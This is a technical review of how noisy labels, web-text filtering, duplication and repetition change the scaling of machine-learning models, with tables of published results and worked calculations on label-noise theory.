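| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.07 | 0.69 |
| Next-token prediction | 0.396 | 0.401 | 3.44 | 1.01 |

The exponent to compare with theory is g = γ/β, in the last column, which describes how the effective amount of data depends on quality. Theory gives an exponent of 1 for simple measurement noise and about 2 for randomly flipped labels. If effective data is D·Q^g, the data term in the loss becomes B/(D·Q^g)^β, so γ equals β times g, as the paper's own appendix derives. The paper instead compares theory with γ, which describes the loss. Because both fitted values of γ are far below 1, it concludes that effective data falls less than proportionally with quality and that the models are more robust than theory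 predicts.

For next-token prediction, g is almost exactly 1. Damaging half the samples reduced the effective data as much as deleting them would have, so by this fit the damaged samples neither helped nor hurt. For translation, g is about 0.7, and halving the quality left 62% of the effective data. The undamaged half accounts for 50 of those 62 points, so the damaged half supplied the other 12, and each damaged pair was worth about a quarter of a clean one. The claim that effective data falls less than proportionally with quality therefore holds only for translation.

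The raw results also allow a direct test of whether data quality changes the floor. If quality affects only the data term, the gap in loss between the worst and best data should shrink at the rate the law predicts. The table compares the average gaps over the three repeats with those from the fitted law.

| Task and training size | Measured gap | Gap from the fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| Translation, 500,000 pairs | 0.25 | 0.23 |
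| Translation, 1 million pairs | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| Translation, 2 million pairs | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Web text, 100 million tokens | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Web text, 1 billion tokens | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Web text, 10 billion tokens | 0.09 | 0.05 |

In translation the gap closed faster than predicted, which fits the view. In web text, the gap at the largest training set was about three-quarters larger than the law predicts. Those three gaps are equally consistent with a gap that levels off at about 0.07 and never closes, which would mean that poor quality had raised the floor. Model size might also explain the result. The researchers used a single small model for each task, so the constant E includes any loss caused by the model's limited size, and a small model might handle damaged text worse as it approaches its capacity. Some other studies of text find that the fitted floor changes with quality.

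The translation floor is even less certain. One fitting method gives 0.07 and the other gives 0.15, and both use data covering only a fourfold range in size.

### Choosing between more labels and better ones

If a noisy example were always worth the same fraction of a clean one, buying data would be simple. With 20% of labels flipped at random, that fraction is 0.36, so a buyer should choose noisy labels whenever they cost less than 36% as much as clean ones. This would hold for any budget, and mixing the two would never be better.

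The same arithmetic helps decide whether to label each example several times. Suppose a budget covers 1,000 labels, each wrong 20% of the time, and unlabelled examples are free. Spread over 1,000 examples, the labels are worth 360 clean ones. If three people label each of 333 examples and the majority wins, the error rate falls to 10.4%, but the whole set is worth only about 209 clean labels. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) also finds, through theory and experiment, that when examples are cheap and labels expensive, it is better to label many examples once, provided the workers' quality is above a threshold.

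Experiments with less artificial errors don't support a fixed rate. In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer questions about text that had two possible answers. Good labels were the correct answers and cost a notional $1 each. Weak labels came from a much smaller model and cost 10 cents each. They trained the model on weak labels first, then on good ones, and looked for the best split at each budget.

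| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were weak |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

On a small budget, the best strategy was to buy only weak labels, because the few good labels the budget allowed could not train the model. On a medium budget, a mixture of weak and good labels worked best. On a large budget, weak labels weren't worth buying even at a tenth of the price of good ones. By then the model had learned what it could from them, and another dollar spent on weak labels added less than a dollar spent on good ones. Because weak labels became less useful as more were bought, no fixed number of them was equivalent to one good label.

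The balance between label quality and quantity also depends on the model. On a broad multiple-choice exam, a few hundred good labels brought out most of a 70-billion-parameter model's existing knowledge, but did not reliably do so for an 8-billion-parameter model. The budget at which quality starts to matter more than quantity therefore seems to be smaller for larger pretrained models, although Mallen and Belrose call their evidence for this weak. The models date from 2024, and all the tasks resembled text in their pretraining data.

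*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (2026) repeats the comparison for models that analyse satellite images. One version of each model trained on a quarter of the image tiles with clean labels, and the other trained on all the tiles with deliberate label errors. At the first, mild error level, the full noisy set gave better results for every type of error, except for one type on a set of burn-scar images. The study qualifies this result, partly because the smaller set also gave the model fewer weight updates, as in the support-ticket experiment. Clean validation labels, on the other hand, helped the clean subset.

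### When the price changes

The value of a noisy example can depend on the rest of the training set. Daras, Cherapanamjeri and Daskalakis (2024), in *How much is a noisy image worth?*, trained more than 80 image generators on mixtures of clean images and images with added random noise. They scored each generator by how closely the statistics of its output matched those of real images, with lower scores being better. These results are for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million images in the full set, at the heaviest noise level in the main experiments.

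| Training images | Score |
|---|---|
| All clean | 1.41 |
| 70% of the clean images, nothing else | 1.65 |
| 10% clean, 90% noisy | 1.68 |
| 30% of the clean images, nothing else | 4.34 |
| All noisy | 5.32 |
| 10% of the clean images, nothing else | 10.57 |

Training on the mixture worked about as well as training on 70% of the clean images alone. The noisy images in the mixture therefore contributed about as much as 60% of the clean set, which makes each worth about two-thirds of a clean image. This agrees with the researchers' estimate that one clean image is worth 1.5 to 1.75 noisy ones at this noise level, as long as at least a tenth of the set is clean. Training on the entirely noisy set worked worse than training on 30% of the clean images, so with no clean images in the set, each noisy image was worth less than a third of a clean one.

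Their explanation is that noise destroys fine detail first. A noisy image still shows a dog in front of a fence, so it can teach structure, while a few clean images supply the texture. In a simplified model, where the data form k clusters and the noise is σ times the clean level, a noisy sample counts as 1/σ⁴ of a clean one for finding the broad structure and 1/σ^(4k−2) for the fine detail. With ten clusters and twice the noise, that is 1/16 for the structure and about one 275-billionth for the detail. The training method still recovers the true distribution in the limit of infinite noisy data. But nobody could collect enough to make up for the lost detail, and the researchers did not match clean performance with noisy images alone at any dataset size from 30,000 to 1.3 million.

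Even random label flips can increase the amount of extra data needed as the target error falls. Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) studied this in one of the simplest learning problems, separating two classes with a flat boundary and a margin on either side. A number of examples proportional to 1/ε contains enough information to reach an error ε. Their efficient algorithm needs a number proportional to 1/ε², and they give evidence that the gap is inherent to fast algorithms. Halving the error then takes four times as many examples instead of twice as many. The reward calculation showed the same pattern, with noise slowing the last stage of learning most.

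The weak labels that Mallen and Belrose used are a different problem, because a small model keeps making mistakes on the same kinds of question. In *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) analysed training a strong model on a weaker one's labels, both directly and after trying to improve them. Under their assumptions, both methods leave an error that an ideal method would avoid.

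The case that more data can make up for poor data is therefore strongest where the experimenter chose the noise, made it random and kept it moderate. Even there, the range of dataset sizes limits what an experiment can show. When 20% of labels are flipped, a noisy set has to be 2.8 times as large as a clean one to match it, which most studies can manage. At 45%, it has to be a hundred times as large. The web-text runs span exactly that range, so a study like them could compare only its largest noisy set with its smallest clean one.

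## The view that large models do best on unfiltered data

Developers of language models usually discard poor text before training. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and one well-known recipe keeps about 1% of it. Some researchers now think that a large enough model, trained for long enough, would do better on the whole archive. They reject premise 3 of the ceiling argument because they think a large model can learn separate patterns for good and poor text, not because they think errors in the data cancel out. In their view, most poor text does no harm and some of it helps.

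### What developers remove, and why

*FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a company's recipe for filtering web pages, which has the usual stages. The team extracts the text from each page and drops adult sites and pages in languages other than English. Fixed rules then remove documents that repeat themselves or contain too few common words, and cut lines of boilerplate. The next stage removes near-duplicates. Finally, two small classifiers score each document, which stays if either score is high enough. To measure how much each stage helped, the team trained a 530-million-parameter model on 10.6 billion tokens of the surviving text.

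| Text after | Combined benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Extraction only | 41.2 |
| Fixed rules | 42.4 |
| Removing near-duplicates | 45.5 |
| Classifiers | 48.2 |

The last gain slightly overstates the recipe's benefit, because one of the classifiers favours documents that resemble the benchmarks' training questions. But *TBDFiltering* (2026) also reports that models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight tasks than models trained on a random sample of the same size.

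In both studies, the model trained on a fixed number of tokens from a supply too large to use up. Each poor page then takes the place of a better one, so filtering should help whether or not data quality sets a ceiling. The disagreement is over whether a model that has trained on all the good text should repeat it or move on to the rest.

"Low quality" also covers different kinds of text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a collection of European Portuguese web text and measures how well several language models predict the documents that each filter removed. Two general quality filters removed text that was harder to predict than the text they kept, while repetitive documents were easier to predict. So some rejected text is noisy, and some has little in it to learn.

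### Matching the filter to the training budget

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that aggressive filtering could make a GPT-like model worse on a wide range of tasks. Gao speculated that a filter's score only approximates how useful text is for training, so selecting too strictly by that score eventually makes the training data less useful.

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) measured how the best amount of filtering changes with the training budget. The study trained models to match images with captions, using either a pool of 128 million pairs or the 10% of pairs that a popular filter kept because their captions fit best. After the models had seen 128 million samples, filtering raised average accuracy across 18 tasks by 7.5 points. Beyond about 450 million samples, the models trained on the whole pool were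 more accurate. By then, the models trained on filtered data had seen each pair about 35 times, while those trained on the whole pool had seen each pair between three and four times.

To explain the reversal, Goyal and colleagues let the exponent b in the learning-curve formula shrink with repetition, halving after a fixed number of repeats. A model learns more from a good pair than from a poor one the first time it sees each, but it can learn more from a new poor pair than from a good one it has seen thirty times. They concluded that developers should filter less strictly as their training budget grows. They also warned that the reversal could come much later with a larger pool, because this kind of training compares images and captions across the whole pool, so ten times as many pairs give a hundred times as many comparisons.

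### The best loss that a dataset allows

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took the idea to its limit for language models and asked whether any filter is worth using once computing is no constraint. Their title refers to Richard Sutton's 2019 essay, which argued that methods built on human judgement eventually lose to simple ones that make better use of more computing. They measure a dataset D by

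L*(D) = lowest loss over all model sizes M and all training lengths N

L* is the limit for a fixed dataset as compute grows, unlike the floor c of a learning curve, which is the limit as the dataset grows. Since a filtered set is part of the pool it came from, comparing L* for the two shows whether the discarded text helps a model trained long enough to use it.

The researchers drew random pools from the 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl collected before 2023. The pools ranged from 670 million to 10 billion tokens, and the models from 15 million to 7 billion parameters. They applied five filters to the smallest pool. The last column is calculated from the shares they report.

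| Filter | What it keeps | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | Documents without many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
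| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb after removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

As computation increased, the unfiltered pool went from the worst of the six datasets to the best. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered pool than on any of the four looser filtered sets, with no sign of a reversal even at 100 billion training tokens. From 330 million parameters upwards, the unfiltered pool beat all five filtered sets once training was long enough, and larger models reached the crossover sooner. The best loss on the unfiltered pool was 3.37, with a billion parameters, and it was still improving with model size.

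Fourteen million tokens is very little for models of this size, so the group repeated the strictest test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text. The unfiltered pool and the looser filters still did better. This is more striking because the test text consisted of English web pages, educational web pages and textbook-like synthetic documents, the sort of writing that filters are meant to select. Three question-answering benchmarks showed roughly the same trends with more noise.

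The models, however, had too little text for their size. A common rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, but a model with a billion parameters and a pool of 670 million tokens has less than one distinct token per parameter. With so little text, almost any extra English sentence helps, and the filters discard many of them. A model with a trillion parameters would have about 31 tokens per parameter from RefinedWeb text alone, if the filter kept 13% of the full archive. The small runs therefore resemble a future in which models have grown much faster than the web.

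### From 10 billion tokens to the whole crawl

Mohri and colleagues compared raw text with RefinedWeb on larger pools, measuring how long a model had to train on the raw pool to beat its best loss on RefinedWeb. The billion-parameter model needed about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. A pool 15 times as large therefore took about 150 times as much training. Larger models needed fewer passes. For an 80-million-parameter model, raw text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but not on the largest.

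For the forecast, they assumed that a developer would either use 600 tokens per parameter, a ratio taken from the model DeepSeek V4, or make four passes over the pool. They fitted a power law to each case. In both fits, the crossover for the whole 240 trillion tokens is near 10^30 operations. They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use about 5 × 10^26, 2,000 times less than the crossover, and cite a forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

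The agreement between the two versions offers limited reassurance. A run takes about six operations per parameter per token, so 10^30 operations at 600 tokens per parameter means a model with about 17 trillion parameters, trained on about 40 passes through the crawl. With four passes, the same number of operations means a very different model, with about 170 trillion parameters. Both forecasts also extrapolate from the same small runs across a 24,000-fold increase in pool size. They apply only to RefinedWeb, because the group did not have the resources to repeat the larger runs with other filters.

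### Random strings and shuffled words

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of clearly low-quality text. The first was random strings of words drawn from a list of 10,000 invented words, each three to eight letters long. The second was additional Common Crawl documents with their words shuffled. In the most extreme case, they added eight times as much shuffled text as there was normal text.

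Adding shuffled text always made the 15-million-parameter model worse. But at 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion training tokens, every shuffled mixture except the eightfold one gave a lower loss than the normal pool alone, and the researchers expect that one to do so too with more training. Shuffled text still shows which words occur together, so "France" and "Paris" turn up in the same document even when the sentence that links them is gone. Random strings carry no such information and mostly didn't help, but they did less harm as models grew.

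The quality-aware scaling law gives each dataset a single quality score. In these results, a document of shuffled words hurt a small model and helped a larger one, so its value depends on the model as well as the data.

### Why poor text can cost so little

A short calculation shows how little a perfect predictor would lose. Suppose a share w of the training documents is junk and the rest is good. The best predictor for the mixture gives every good document at least 1 − w times the probability that the best predictor for good text would give it. Its loss on a good document is therefore higher by at most

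ln(1/(1 − w))

for the whole document, however long. Suppose the strictest filter in the study were right, and 97.9% of documents were junk. The limit would be 3.9 per document, or about 0.004 per token in a document of 1,000 tokens. Once the opening words have shown what kind of document it is, the junk has almost no further effect on the predictions.

Real models fall short of this, and small ones fall furthest short. Mohri and colleagues use a simplified linear model to explain why. It has to learn several separate tasks, of which some stand for good text and some for junk, and it has room for only r of them. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on measure the importance of each task, from largest to smallest, then

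lowest error = noise + σ²(r+1) + σ²(r+2) + …

A model with enough capacity can learn every task, so the junk tasks do no harm. If capacity is too small, the model fails to learn the tasks that count least in training, so common junk can displace rare good text. The proof assumes that the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to.

That assumption fails at the start of a document. In one experiment with two parts shuffled text to one part normal text, the mixture gave a lower average loss than the normal pool, but not on the first token. Before the first word, there is no evidence of whether the text is shuffled, so the best prediction for the mixture is wrong for normal text. The group doesn't expect larger models to fix this. Premise 3 therefore holds here, though only for a few tokens per document.

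False statements are a more serious exception, because the calculation above limits the total loss on a document but not where the loss falls. If most pages about France gave its capital as Copenhagen and otherwise read like good pages, nearly all of the 3.9 could fall on the one word a user would want. The average loss would hardly change, but the model would give the wrong answer. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that false text could do harm if it looks just like good text, and they expect a model that sees enough such pages to learn the wrong capital.

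They argue that such text is rare in Common Crawl. They searched the crawl by keyword for documents related to questions in four subjects from the MMLU exam, and had a language model judge whether each document supported or refuted the correct answer.

| Subject | Supporting documents, on average | Refuting documents, on average |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
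| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

The ratio is reassuring for these subjects, but the group chose them because their keywords are rare, and few people write false web pages about medical genetics. Diets, vaccines and elections would be a harder test.

An appendix to the study gives a rule for when a filter helps. It treats a large model's answer as a vote among the training examples most similar to the question. Let p be the share of those examples with the right answer, t the share of right examples that pass the filter, and f the share of wrong examples that pass. The filter lowers the loss by

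−ln(p + (1 − p)·f/t)

which is positive only if right examples pass more often than wrong ones. If p is 50% and right examples pass twice as often, the gain is 0.29. If p is already 95%, the same filter gains only 0.025. A strict filter may also remove most of the few pages that answer a rare question. If wrong examples then pass twice as often as right ones, the loss rises by 0.05 at a p of 95%. On this account the case against filters depends on p being high, and p is what the keyword search tried to estimate.

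### Twenty-three versions of the web

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, made 23 datasets from Common Crawl for *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, 14 by filtering and 9 by having a language model rewrite pages. They trained more than 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters on 100 million to 200 billion tokens. They then fitted the Chinchilla law, which has a model term A/N^α, a data term B/D^β and a floor E, to each dataset. If the only effect of poor text were that models needed more of it, filtering would change B and leave the exponents and the floor alone, but all five constants changed. These are the data constants and floors from one set of their projections, where each row adds a filter to the row above.

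| Dataset | B | β | Floor E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages removed | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Pages with code and placeholder text removed | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Exact duplicates removed | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Each filter lowered B, which reduces the loss, but also lowered β, which makes the loss fall more slowly as tokens are added. Such a filter helps most at small scale. With the rounded constants, the data term of the starting set falls below that of the set without code and placeholder text at around a billion tokens. It would fall below that of the set without duplicates only well into the trillions, far beyond any run in the study. The floors show no clear order, and the fits often push them towards zero, so they are the least reliable column.

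Ardalani and colleagues found many such crossings between datasets. The best choice of dataset also depended on whether a developer was limited by computing power, training text or model size. For a training run as large as Llama 3.1's, the ideal number of tokens per parameter differed between datasets by a factor of up to 182.

Filtering by some common measures of quality worked badly. Keeping only pages with a high PageRank, which measures how many important pages link to a page, did not beat the starting set for that test. Pages missing from the ranking table gave better results, probably because they were newer. Removing duplicates worked very well. Removing exact copies left 83% of the text, and the group projected that it would cut the computation needed to reach a given loss about a hundredfold. Looser matching, which also removes near-copies, cut the computation further.

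### Where the two studies conflict

Both groups found that the ranking of datasets changes with scale, so a developer who picks a filter by training small models on each candidate may pick the wrong one. Mohri and colleagues expect the unfiltered crawl to be best at large scale. Ardalani and colleagues project that no dataset is best in all cases, and that removing duplicates helps at every scale likely to matter soon.

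Much of the conflict comes from what each group tested.

| | Mohri and colleagues | Ardalani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | Raw crawl in all languages | English pages, already selected for predictability |
| Use of each document | Many passes | One pass |
| What a filter costs | The text it discards | Nothing, since new text replaces it |
| Distinct text per dataset | Up to 10 billion tokens | Up to 200 billion tokens |

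Ardalani and colleagues never trained on anything as raw as the crawl that Mohri and colleagues recommend, since an English filter alone removes 72% of that crawl. Their one-pass rule also meant that a strict filter never left a model short of text, which is the main drawback of filtering in the Mohri study. Mohri and colleagues' unfiltered pools contained few duplicates, the defect that Ardalani and colleagues found most harmful, because a random sample of 10 billion tokens rarely includes both copies of a page. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that the full crawl has a larger share of duplicates.

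The shifting exponents also affect how far the forecast of 10^30 operations can be trusted. If filtering changes how steeply loss falls with more text, the computation needed for raw text to outperform filtered text depends on two curves with different slopes. Over a 24,000-fold increase in pool size, a small error in either slope could make the forecast much too high or much too low.

### Repeated text

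A developer who filters strictly runs out of text sooner and has to repeat it. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that a model learns almost as much from about four passes over a whole dataset as from the same amount of new text, and that returns then diminish. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (2025), Fang, Pouransari and colleagues compared datasets filtered to different degrees at several training budgets. They found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text could beat a single pass over an unfiltered set ten times as large.

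In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) found the same for German, which has far less web text than English. They trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens in total and averaged the scores on six benchmarks.

| Training text | Distinct tokens | Passes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 billion | 1 | 34.4 |
| Coherent documents only | 100 billion | 1 | 36.5 |
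| Coherent, informative and educational | 28 billion | 3.6 | 39.2 |
| Another group's strict filter | 21 billion | 4.8 | 33.1 |

The advantage of the best filtered set lasted even after seven passes. The other group's filter did worse than no filter at all, which Aynetdinov and colleagues attribute to the weaker models that chose its text. However, the experiment is limited evidence against unfiltered training, because the random sample contained only about a quarter of the German documents available. The budget was therefore too small to use the whole pool even once, and Mohri and colleagues also expect filters to do better under those conditions.

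All of these experiments repeat a whole dataset evenly, but in a real crawl some documents appear hundreds of times and most appear once. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) devoted a fixed 10% of the training tokens to repeated documents and varied how many times each one appeared. Loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters, the worst case was about 155 copies of a pool of 4.5 million tokens. That run did only as well as one without repeats that used 67% as much computation.

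Chudnovsky and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simple linear model with missing inputs. Data repeated only a few times has little influence, and the model can easily memorise a tiny pool repeated thousands of times without disturbing anything else. Between these extremes, the repeated pool is too influential to ignore and too large to memorise harmlessly, so the model mistakes its quirks for general patterns. The worst-case waste grew with model size, from 19% at 34 million parameters to 33% at 344 million. The 33% figure depends on a curve fitted to six runs, so the overall pattern is more certain than the exact number.

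Translations and paraphrases are harder to find and delete than exact copies, which are easy to remove. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) give evidence that translations and paraphrases act more like exact copies as models improve. They compared the weight changes a model would make after reading a document with those it would make after reading its translation. The two changes had little in common in weak models but pointed in similar directions in stronger ones, so the translation taught the stronger models little that was new. They also searched for close neighbours among 190 million documents from a collection that had already been deduplicated. Above about 10 million documents, near-matches became much more common than expected from the trend at smaller sizes.

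They express the result as an effective sample size. If n documents contain K distinct meanings, and ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how far a model treats two versions of one meaning as the same, then

effective sample size = n / (1 + ρ·(n − 1)/K)

Ten million documents with a million distinct meanings are equivalent to about 5 million independent documents for a weak model with ρ at 0.1, and about a million for a strong model with ρ at 0.9. As the number of documents n grows while the number of distinct meanings K stays fixed, the effective size levels off at K/ρ, so more documents of the same kind eventually add almost nothing. This limit is lower for the stronger model.

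To test how near-duplicates affect training, Kazdan and colleagues trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million documents. Even small pools did little harm to small models, but the harm grew quickly with model size. Extrapolating from the small models would therefore have underestimated the harm to large ones. The experiment used exact copies instead of near-duplicates, so it shows a worst case.

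This finding complicates the advice to use all the data. The full crawl contains more distinct meanings than any filtered part of it, which favours unfiltered training, but many of its extra documents repeat what is already there, and large models gain least from those. That gives developers a reason to remove duplicates, but not to remove badly written pages.

### What would settle it

The decisive experiment would train models on equal samples of the raw crawl, including its natural share of duplicates, with and without filtering, until the loss stopped falling. It would also need a third arm that removes only duplicates, because neither study separates the effect of removing them from the effect of other filtering. The models would have to be at least as large as the largest current ones. The tests would have to include factual questions on disputed subjects as well as average loss, because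 a model can have a low average loss and still answer some of those questions wrongly.

Mohri and colleagues forecast that raw text would overtake filtered text on the whole crawl only at about 10^30 operations, more than anyone can now use to train a single model. The power laws behind this forecast also predict how much computation raw text needs to overtake filtered text on pools of 100 billion or a trillion tokens, and a large laboratory could test those predictions much sooner.

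## Whether label errors cancel out or mislead

Mohri and colleagues treated a large model's answer as a vote among similar training examples. This idea is also useful for labelled data, because a network with enough examples learns to give the most common label for each kind of case. Premise 3 of the ceiling argument holds for label errors that change which label is most common, but not for those that only reduce its majority.

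### Three kinds of error

*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) sorts the standard models of label error by what the probability of an error depends on. Symmetric errors are equally likely for every case and fall evenly on the wrong classes, as when a bored worker clicks at random. The rate of class-dependent errors varies with the true class, so a labeller may often label wolves as dogs but rarely label dogs as wolves. The rate of case-dependent errors also varies within a class, so a labeller may correctly label a wolf in a snowy forest but label a wolf on a lawn as a dog.

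Take three classes, A, B and C, and cases that certainly belong to A.

| Errors on class A | Labelled A | Labelled B | Labelled C | Answer learned from unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40%, spread evenly | 60% | 20% | 20% | A |
| 55%, spread evenly | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% | A |
| 55%, all to B | 45% | 55% | 0% | B |

A is still the most common label when the 55% of wrong labels are split between B and C, but if they all go to B, more data only makes the network more confident in B. The errors in the last row are still random label noise, because their rate depends only on the true class.

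The majority vote enlarges the errors that it doesn't remove. Suppose the three classes are equally common, and labellers mark 55% of A cases as B but make no other mistakes. Then 18% of all labels are wrong, but the network gets every A wrong, which is a third of all cases. If labellers instead mislabel 40% of each class, with the errors split evenly between the other two classes, more than twice as many labels are wrong but the network makes no mistakes.

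Where the answer is certain, a wrong label can be the most common one for a kind of case only if at least half the labels on cases of that kind are wrong. A share w of wrong labels can therefore mislead a network on at most 2w of all cases. Diochnos gives an example close to this bound, in which an adversary who chooses which labels to change can force an error of ε by changing only slightly more than ε/2 of them.

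In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove exactly when the most common label can be trusted. If every case has a certain answer, the true class must receive more labels than any other class on every kind of case. With ten classes and evenly spread errors, almost 90% of the labels can be wrong. If some answers are uncertain, a guarantee for every possible problem requires the errors to fall evenly on the wrong classes, though the error rate may differ from case to case.

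Label errors can raise a network's loss without lowering its accuracy. If 40% of training labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, the network learns to give a case that clearly belongs to class A only a 60% probability of being A. Its top answer is still right, but its loss on correctly labelled cases settles at −ln(0.6), or 0.51, instead of zero.

### When the true answer is uncertain

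Suppose doctors miss 40% of the patients who have a disease and never diagnose it in a healthy one. If patients with certain symptoms have the disease with probability p, the records show it in a share 0.6p of them. A network trained on the records predicts the disease only when that share exceeds one half, which requires p to exceed 0.83, although it should predict the disease whenever p exceeds 0.5.

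| True probability p | Share in the records | Best answer | Network's answer, threshold 0.5 | Network's answer, threshold 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.24 | No | No | No |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.54 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If 40% of sick patients are recorded as healthy, the network will predict "healthy" even for patients whose symptoms give them a probability p of being sick between 0.5 and 0.83, however many records it trains on. If patients were spread evenly over all values of p, the network's error could not fall below 36%, compared with an irreducible error of 25%. If symptoms always showed whether a patient was sick, the same missed diagnoses would not raise the error, because 60% of sick patients would still be labeled correctly.

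A lower threshold repairs the damage. If labellers mark a share a of negatives as positive and a share b of positives as negative, the right threshold is

(1 + a − b)/2

which is 0.3 here. The repair works as long as a + b is below 1, the usual condition for class-dependent errors in Diochnos's survey, because the recorded share then still rises with p. One of the two rates can even exceed one half. It would be wrong to say, then, that the labels have lost the information about these patients. The default way of reading them gives the wrong answer.

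The repair needs the error rates, which the records alone don't supply. Suppose no group of patients has more than 60% of its members recorded as having the disease. The same records could arise if doctors miss 40% of cases and the clearest symptoms are conclusive, or if doctors miss nobody and the symptoms never make the disease more than 60% likely. Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), in *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show that this ambiguity is general. They estimate the error rates from noisy labels by assuming a particular mathematical form for the difference between the classes, so their estimates are reliable only to the extent that this assumption is.

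### What theory allows when errors depend on the case

Zhu and colleagues measure how much of the right answer's lead survives in the labels, one kind of case at a time. They call this the relative signal strength. With two classes it is

(noisy probability − ½) / (true probability − ½)

or zero if the two probabilities fall on opposite sides of one half. For symmetric flips at rate η it equals 1 − 2η, the same factor that set the price of a randomly flipped label. For the patients above, it is 0.1 at p = 0.9 and zero at p = 0.7.

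Let ε be the share of cases whose signal strength is no higher than some value κ. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess error is then roughly

ε + 1/(κ·√n)

in the worst case. The first term is a floor and the second is the price of noise, so both views of poor data appear in one formula. Halving κ means that four times as many labels are needed to shrink the second term as far, and no number of labels shrinks the first. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method using only the noisy labels can do much better on every problem of this kind. They also prove that the simplest method, which ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, does about this well. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) contains a similar worst-case bound, with a floor proportional to the noise level.

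Label errors can do much more harm in the worst case than in a typical one, but errors that depend on the case need not raise the error floor. If every case has a certain answer and its own error rate, and all the rates stay below some limit under one half, the correct label remains the more likely one for every case. Diochnos describes a malicious labeller who gets a random chance to alter each label, with a fixed probability below one half, and may use it or not. The guarantee on the number of examples needed is the same as for random flips, because each time the labeller declines to flip a label, the right rule gains one agreement with the data and a wrong rule gains at most one. A malicious labeller is dangerous when it can also choose which cases to alter.

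Learning can take fewer labels when errors cluster on hard cases than when they are spread evenly. Mazumdar, Mukherjee and Vardhan (2026), in *Rare-Tail Statistics For Learning Biased Gaussian Halfspaces with Label Noise*, study a rare class separated from a common one by a flat boundary. If 1% of cases are rare and labellers flip 5% of all labels at random, about five in six of the "rare" labels are wrong, and the mislabelled cases come from anywhere in the common class. If the errors cluster near the boundary, the false "rare" labels lie close to the true ones and help to show where the boundary is. To reach an error rate of about p, where p is now the rare class's share, their method needs a number of labels that grows roughly as 1/p. The best known fast method for evenly spread errors needs about 1/p². Their proof covers only idealised, bell-shaped data, but they argue that crowd workers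 do make errors in this way, agreeing on typical cases and answering almost at random on ambiguous ones.

### How people's errors compare with simulated ones

CIFAR-10N is a version of the CIFAR-10 photographs for which three people labelled each training image. Its "Worst" label set uses a wrong label whenever any of the three gave one, and 40.21% of its labels are wrong. To estimate how many of these errors mislead, Zhu and colleagues trained one simple classifier on the original labels and another on the "Worst" labels, and used their predictions to approximate the true and noisy probabilities. By this estimate, a wrong label is more likely than the correct one on at most 4% of images, compared with the maximum of 80% given by the two-to-one bound.

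Their accuracy figures support the same conclusion. They trained a simple classifier on image features from DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels, and did not correct for label noise.

| Human labels used for training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority of three people | 98.69% |
| One person per image (three versions) | 98.65% to 98.80% |
| "Worst" | 95.71% |

A single person's labels worked as well as a majority vote of three, so on these images most individual mistakes cancelled out. The "Worst" labels lowered performance by about three points, which is close to the estimated share of misled images.

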